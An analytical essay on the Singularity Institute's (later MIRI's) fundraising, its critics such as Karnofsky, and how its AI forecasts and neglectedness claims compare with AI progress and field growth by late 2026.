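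The 2009 theft also troubled Karnofsky, who had seen no adequate public explanation of it. Muehlhauser wrote that two former employees had taken the money, and that the Institute had won judgments against both and recovered several thousand dollars so far. At least three staff members now checked the accounts.

Muehlhauser agreed that the Institute had been badly run, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed in public about why. Yudkowsky wrote that the recent improvements had required more funding than the Institute had in earlier years. Muehlhauser answered that this was not obvious to him, because many of the changes had cost very little and came from a beginner's guide to running a charity. When he became executive director and phoned the Institute's advisers, most of them said that nobody at the Institute had ever asked for their advice.

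Yudkowsky then explained that he had meant that he knew he lacked the ability to run the organisation, and that donations had kept it going long enough to hire someone who could. This was a reason to be glad of past donations, but not evidence that further donations would do much good.

Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, from which they could recommend grants later. He thought withholding money from the Institute would do more for its mission than donating, because the staff would have a reason to improve. Muehlhauser objected that the Institute was already improving, that further improvements cost money, and that reforming it was probably easier than founding a replacement.

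Muehlhauser defended only the Institute's progress and did not say that time was running out, although anyone who believed in the "window of opportunity" Emerson described in 2007 would have found Karnofsky's advice reckless.

### The "arrogance problem"

In January 2012, four months before the critique, Muehlhauser had asked Less Wrong readers for help with what he called the Institute's "arrogance problem". He thought the staff came across as arrogant and perhaps were. This was awkward for a charity whose case implied that a handful of people were doing some of the most important work in the world. The staff could sound boastful if they stated the stakes plainly, but playing them down would hide their reason for asking for money.

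In a discussion of staff pay on Less Wrong, Muehlhauser wrote that he earned $48,000 a year for about 60 hours' work a week. He said that on a lower salary he could not have taken a taxi to the eye doctor, and would have spent an hour and a half each way on buses instead of working on existential risk. He added that future civilisations "would look back on this decision as profoundly stupid".

One reader objected that this assumed both that the Institute was right about the danger and that nobody else was as well qualified to deal with it. Muehlhauser asked where he had said that. The reader had overstated Muehlhauser's claim, but the remark about a taxi could easily be read that way. A supporter thought the defence was unnecessary, because any employer in an expensive city has to pay enough to keep its staff.

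The staff did become more willing to admit faults. In his reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser wrote that people at the Institute, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He helped launch the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) partly because he thought the staff needed rationality training themselves. Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's openness about the Institute's problems as a significant point in its favour.

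The appeals also became somewhat more factual. In the summer of 2011 the staff had called a rationality camp "wildly successful". In December 2012 they reported that four people at a week-long research workshop had made enough progress for one to three papers, by the participants' own estimate. Readers could later check that estimate by counting the papers. It is hard to know how much of this change came from the January discussion, since Muehlhauser was reforming the Institute in many other ways.

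### The two drives of 2012

The summer drive ended on 31 July, less than three months after the critique, and had raised less than half its goal when the staff sent a reminder that month. If Karnofsky deterred donors, he did not do so for long, because gifts for the whole of 2012 were about 51% higher than in 2011. However, some of this money was for CFAR, and a single donor could make a large difference. One programmer said he gave $130,000 in 2012, about 13% of the year's total.

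Eight sponsors offered $115,000 for the winter drive, and the Singularity Institute (2012) later moved the drive's closing date from 5 to 20 January 2013. One of the sponsors, Mihály Bárász, had also taken part in the research workshop. Readers again reported their gifts on Less Wrong. Two people gave $20,000 each, together more than a third of the sum needed, and every other gift readers mentioned was under $10,000. One supporter already gave $1,000 a month and planned to save less for retirement to give more.

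The staff gave no date for AI in the winter appeal, not even "this century" or "the coming decades". A year earlier they were still quoting Tallinn's prediction that machines would take over this century. Now they referred readers to a summary called "Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence" for an explanation of why the work mattered. They still urged people to donate at once and "seize a better than usual chance to move our work forward".

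The Institute gave its own readiness as the reason to donate now. After twelve years of building a community, the staff declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". In the copy on its website, MIRI first claims "Mission Accomplished" and then qualifies it, while the Less Wrong version has only the more modest wording. The staff said the community now included qualified researchers they could hire if they had the money. This answered GiveWell's question better than Murray had, because it named something extra donations would buy. It also gave donors a reason to act that year whether AI was 20 or 80 years away.

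In the comments, though, Yudkowsky sounded less certain that researchers were waiting to be hired. He said he had tried less hard to find people for the core research than to find money. He suspected that with enough money he could simply approach the right people, "but I haven't tried it!" The staff also listed recruiting mathematicians in the appeal as something they still had to do.

A reader who could afford to give to only one group asked whether to choose the Institute or CFAR, which was holding its own fundraising drive. Yudkowsky replied that an extra dollar was probably worth more at CFAR at the time, because CFAR was young and had little funding, and the Institute could not succeed in the long run without CFAR. But he was so unsure that flipping a coin would be close to his position. Muehlhauser told people to support whichever group excited them more. The reader gave $250 to the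 Institute.

These answers were unusually candid for a fundraising drive. Yudkowsky told a donor that another charity could probably make slightly better use of the money. The staff had also moved far from Salamon's 2009 estimate. Three years later, they could not say which of two closely related organisations would do more good with an extra dollar.

### The sale of the Summit and the new name

The Institute could concentrate on research partly because it no longer ran the Singularity Summit. Singularity University, an educational organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, acquired the conference in 2012. The staff put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, so the sale did not pay for their daily work and they still needed donations.

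The fund was small for its purpose, since Muehlhauser thought a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year. The money could help recruit a team, but at $3 million a year, everything the Institute received for assets in 2012 would last about 40 days. A fully matched winter drive would add another four weeks.

The staff told donors that they would change the Institute's name as part of the sale, and did so in January 2013. The new name, "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", matched the turn to research and left out "Singularity", which newspapers and magazines associated with Kurzweil and the year 2045.

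## How the claims compare with what happened later

In 2000 the Institute's staff forecast that their own AI would exceed human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but they never built it. Ten days before the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders were still struggling with the theory of how to make such a machine safe, and MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported "limited progress" in the research that had excited them most. The nanotechnology forecasts behind the 2010 deadline also failed.

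The staff had made their forecast conditional on funding, and they never received the $100 million or more that Yudkowsky thought the last stage would cost. But DeepMind was spending hundreds of millions of pounds a year by 2019 and had not built a smarter-than-human AI by 2020, so more money would probably not have made the forecast come true.

### AI's abilities in late 2026

The later claims were much less likely to turn out wrong. In 2007 the staff told donors that humanity would "likely" create a powerful AI "in the coming decades", and in 2010 they printed Jaan Tallinn's prediction that machines would take over from people this century. As of late 2026, AI systems are clearly powerful, and they are smarter than people at some tasks but not others.

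METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person needs for it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and that on coding and optimisation models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

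Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even the impressive figures are misleading. He compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If AI's performance on real work improved as fast as it did on METR's benchmark, the 33-fold gap would close in about five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's in-house figure was growing much more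 slowly, so closing the gap could take far longer.

The Institute also expected AI to speed up its own development, and METR looked for this at Anthropic in October 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

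A doubled pace could be the start of an intelligence explosion, but it could also come from a one-off improvement in researchers' tools. An explosion requires each gain to lead to another at least as large, and so far METR has measured only one step.

Events have since counted against people who dismissed the Institute's later claims as absurdly early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found nearly all of them too slow. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Prize problems in September 2026. Todd himself had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. But he scored only recent forecasts, and his results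 don't support the forecast of 2000, which was too early. He also noted that AI has not yet had the large effects on economic output or employment that one would expect from a machine able to do everything people do.

### Why an undated claim is hard to get wrong

"In the coming decades" would have been true whether powerful AI arrived in 2015 or 2055, and Tallinn's prediction cannot be proved wrong before 2100. When such a claim comes true, its author deserves some credit for being right that AI was possible, which many of those polled at AI@50 in 2006 doubted, but little credit for timing.

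A vague forecast earns less credit for being right than a specific one, because it risked less. Suppose that in 2010 one forecaster is sure AI will come this century but has no idea when, and so gives each of the 90 remaining years a chance of about 1.1%. Another gives 4% to each year from 2021 to 2040 and spreads the other 20% over the rest of the century. If AI arrives in 2030, the second forecaster gave that year 3.6 times as much probability as the first did. If it arrives in 2070, she gave that year less than a third as much as the first did.

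A dated forecast is also useful when it is wrong. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, contains many predictions that anyone could check. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They could then use the error to correct the rest of their schedule. At the 65% pace, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence moves from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The Institute's donors could not make such a correction, because no event in 2009 could have shown that a forecast for "the coming decades" was running late.

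Some people at the Summits did risk giving dates. The dates that Peter Voss and Ben Goertzel gave in 2007 have passed. Shane Legg's date of 2028 and Ray Kurzweil's of 2029 are still in the future, and look far less eccentric now than when the two men first gave them.

The Institute may have been more right about urgency than its staff could have known. In late 2023 most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when AGI would arrive, and the median answer was nine years, or about 2032. If a theory of safe AI takes 20 years to develop, work on it had to begin by about 2012 to be finished by then. But nobody knows how long the theory will take, and MIRI's researchers do not think it is nearly finished.

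### From a handful of people to about 1,100

The neglectedness claim has held up best. The Institute spent $644,669 in 2010, and the next year its staff gave Karnofsky a list of four salaries. MIRI forecast a 2020 budget of $6.4 million to $7.4 million, roughly 10 to 11 times the Institute's 2010 spending. Other groups received larger sums. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, more than 15 times what the Singularity Institute spent in 2010.

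Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research and the rest on subjects such as policy. If 10 to 30 people did in 2010, which is only a guess, the field grew by 27% to 37% a year for 15 years. An investor would have been very lucky to match that. It was therefore reasonable to expect that early money could grow by attracting people, though the growth rate does not show who caused the growth.

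AI safety has grown enormously, but so has the industry whose products it is meant to make safe. Whether the field is still neglected depends on the comparison. At an assumed $300,000 per person, its 1,100 people cost $330 million a year. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, about 300 times as much.

Karnofsky spent several years considering whether experts had overlooked the problem or had good reasons to ignore it. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled that he had first assumed experts had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to state them. He thought one of these counterarguments might be the distinction between tools and agents, which he had put to the Institute in 2012.

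Karnofsky gave the details in a longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation that grew out of GiveWell Labs. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in AI and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message was very similar to the Institute's, but clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem. None of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools.

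A conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 persuaded him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that the subject really was neglected and that experts had not already settled it. In his view, no academic field had the relevant expertise, and nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

He then worried that he was too late, because the same events might have convinced other donors and the cause might no longer be neglected. During 2015 he decided that the cause was still a good opportunity, partly because he had also come to expect transformative AI sooner, although in 2012 he had listed timing among his lesser doubts.

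### What the early gifts supported

Karnofsky changed his mind about the Institute's community as well as about AI. In 2012 he had seen the community as prone to grand plans and thin arguments. In 2016 he called its concern with AI "a case of genuine early insight and impact". He was particularly impressed by the reasoning of Carl Shulman, a former Institute researcher. He had once believed that many of MIRI's supporters relied on tiny probabilities of vast benefits, but he found that its staff did not.

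This is strong evidence that the early work had influence, because it comes from the Institute's most careful critic and he controlled a great deal of money. However, Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who was close to the community, and thought that his changing social circle had played a minor part. He also called the importance of the cause "far from a settled case", and he did not say that donors should have ignored his 2012 advice. He thought MIRI had improved a good deal since then, so he may have been right to wait.

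The research workshop that the staff described in their winter 2012 appeal led to further work. Paul Christiano, then a student, was one of the four participants. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, released in January 2014, Luke Muehlhauser reported that Christiano was still developing the mathematics from the workshop and had just spoken about it at Harvard. Christiano later led research on AI alignment at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Some of the money donors gave in 2012 therefore reached a person who became central to the field. But he was already interested in the subject and might have had much the same career without the workshop.

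In the same conversation Muehlhauser said that for most of its history the Institute had worked on strategy, community-building and rationality training, which other groups had since taken over. An early donor judging the results should therefore look mainly at the community. Present-day fundraisers do this. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, tells donors on its website that research into extremely neglected topics has a "surprisingly strong track record". It cites the early work of Bostrom, Shulman, Yudkowsky and Christiano, which it calls "crucial" for much of what people now do to reduce the risk from AI. The staff concede that these four did not get everything right, "or even most things".

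Forethought is asking for money, and the four people it chose as examples all succeeded. That choice leaves out less successful work, including some of Yudkowsky's. In 2000 he was working on two neglected dangers, nanotechnology and AI, and only AI makes a good example for a fundraising appeal.

### Failed research and a faster race

In *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), repeated a December 2020 statement that the research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". That programme started years after the Summit ended, so its failure does not reflect directly on gifts made before 2013, but Bourgon's other judgements do. He thought the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most researchers were working on topics that missed the main difficulties. If he is right, the field that early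 donors helped to create is large but not close to solving the problem they gave money for.

MIRI now puts policy and public communication ahead of research, and wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon also recalled that the founders first tried to build such an AI as fast as possible because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. The earliest donors funded that project, which its founder soon came to consider a mistake.

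A more serious charge is that the Institute helped speed up the development of dangerous AI. Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Summit, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. In *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of modern AI, the journalist Cade Metz describes how they used the event to reach Peter Thiel. Hassabis knew that Thiel had been a strong chess player, so at a gathering in Thiel's house he talked to him about chess instead of pitching the company. Thiel invited them back, heard the pitch and became one of DeepMind's first investors. Google bought the company in 2014.

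Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in a social media post in February 2023, writing that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was taunting an opponent, but he was in a position to know about OpenAI.

Whether this outweighs the good depends on how many years the Institute's work brought forward a theory of safe AI (*a*) and the arrival of AI (*b*). Nobody has measured either. The time between having the theory and AI's arrival grows by *a* − *b* years. If the Institute brought the theory forward by one year and AI by three, that time shrank by two years, which left the world worse off by the donors' own standard.

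However, DeepMind's founders took the danger seriously, and Bourgon points out that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If less worried people would otherwise have built the leading companies a few years later, the introduction may have done more good than harm, although the companies have kept racing since their heads signed the statement.

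Karnofsky's change of mind led to a similar problem. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, more than 46 times what the Institute spent in 2010. The early community had helped persuade Karnofsky, and OpenAI later became one of the leading competitors in AI. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the interviewer asked him whether he regretted the grant.

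Thiel later lost patience with the people he had funded. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, describes a dinner in November 2023 at which Thiel warned Altman that Yudkowsky had won over much of OpenAI's staff. If Thiel was right, the Institute had partly succeeded in spreading its concern about AI, so his complaint is poor evidence that his gifts were wasted. It does support Karnofsky's suspicion in 2012 that Thiel wanted faster innovation more than he wanted a theory of Friendly AI.

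### The missing comparison

None of this measures what an extra dollar donated in 2007 or 2010 achieved. Measuring that would require comparing what happened with what would have happened without the donation, which nobody has observed.

Much of this might have happened without the Institute. Bostrom was already writing about the risks of superintelligence at Oxford. Bourgon credits the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 with making the public and policymakers take the danger much more seriously, so capable AI may have drawn more attention to it in a few months than the Institute did in years. If capable AI was bound to draw that attention, the benefit of the early gifts was having researchers and ideas ready when it came, which could be worth a great deal or almost nothing.

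Even if the Institute as a whole changed history, a particular gift may not have. The Institute might have held the 2006 Summit, and Yudkowsky might have written his essays, on 90% of the money. The last tenth would then have gone to something else, such as a conference trip or a slightly larger reserve. Comparing the $200,000 drive of 2006 with the failed drive of 2007 does not show what difference such gifts made, because nobody can point to anything the Institute would have achieved with the money the second drive failed to raise.

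Salamon's estimate of eight lives saved per dollar is harder still to check. Nobody could check it after human extinction, and if people survive, they will not know whether a given dollar made the difference, because her inputs left a 36% chance of escaping an AI disaster even with no safeguards.

People also remember the successes. Suppose that 100 small charities each take up a strange, neglected cause, and that each has a 2% chance of being proved right. About two of them probably will be, and their supporters will look wise, although the other 98 had the same chance. When Karnofsky studied the history of philanthropy, he doubted that luck explained everything, because he had found many successes among the very few largest foundations, a group too small to contain many forgotten failures. That reasoning does not apply to the Singularity Institute, which had $32,450 at the end of 2004,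 because tiny charities with alarming theories are common and nobody keeps a list of those that closed.

Nanotechnology is partly comparable to AI. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought it was the more urgent danger, and the case for early work on it, like the later case for AI, cited a near date, enormous stakes and few people paying attention. The weapons he feared have not appeared. Someone who gave money in 2000 to prevent a nanotechnological war could have reasoned just as carefully as someone who gave money for Friendly AI, but would see far fewer results from the donation today.
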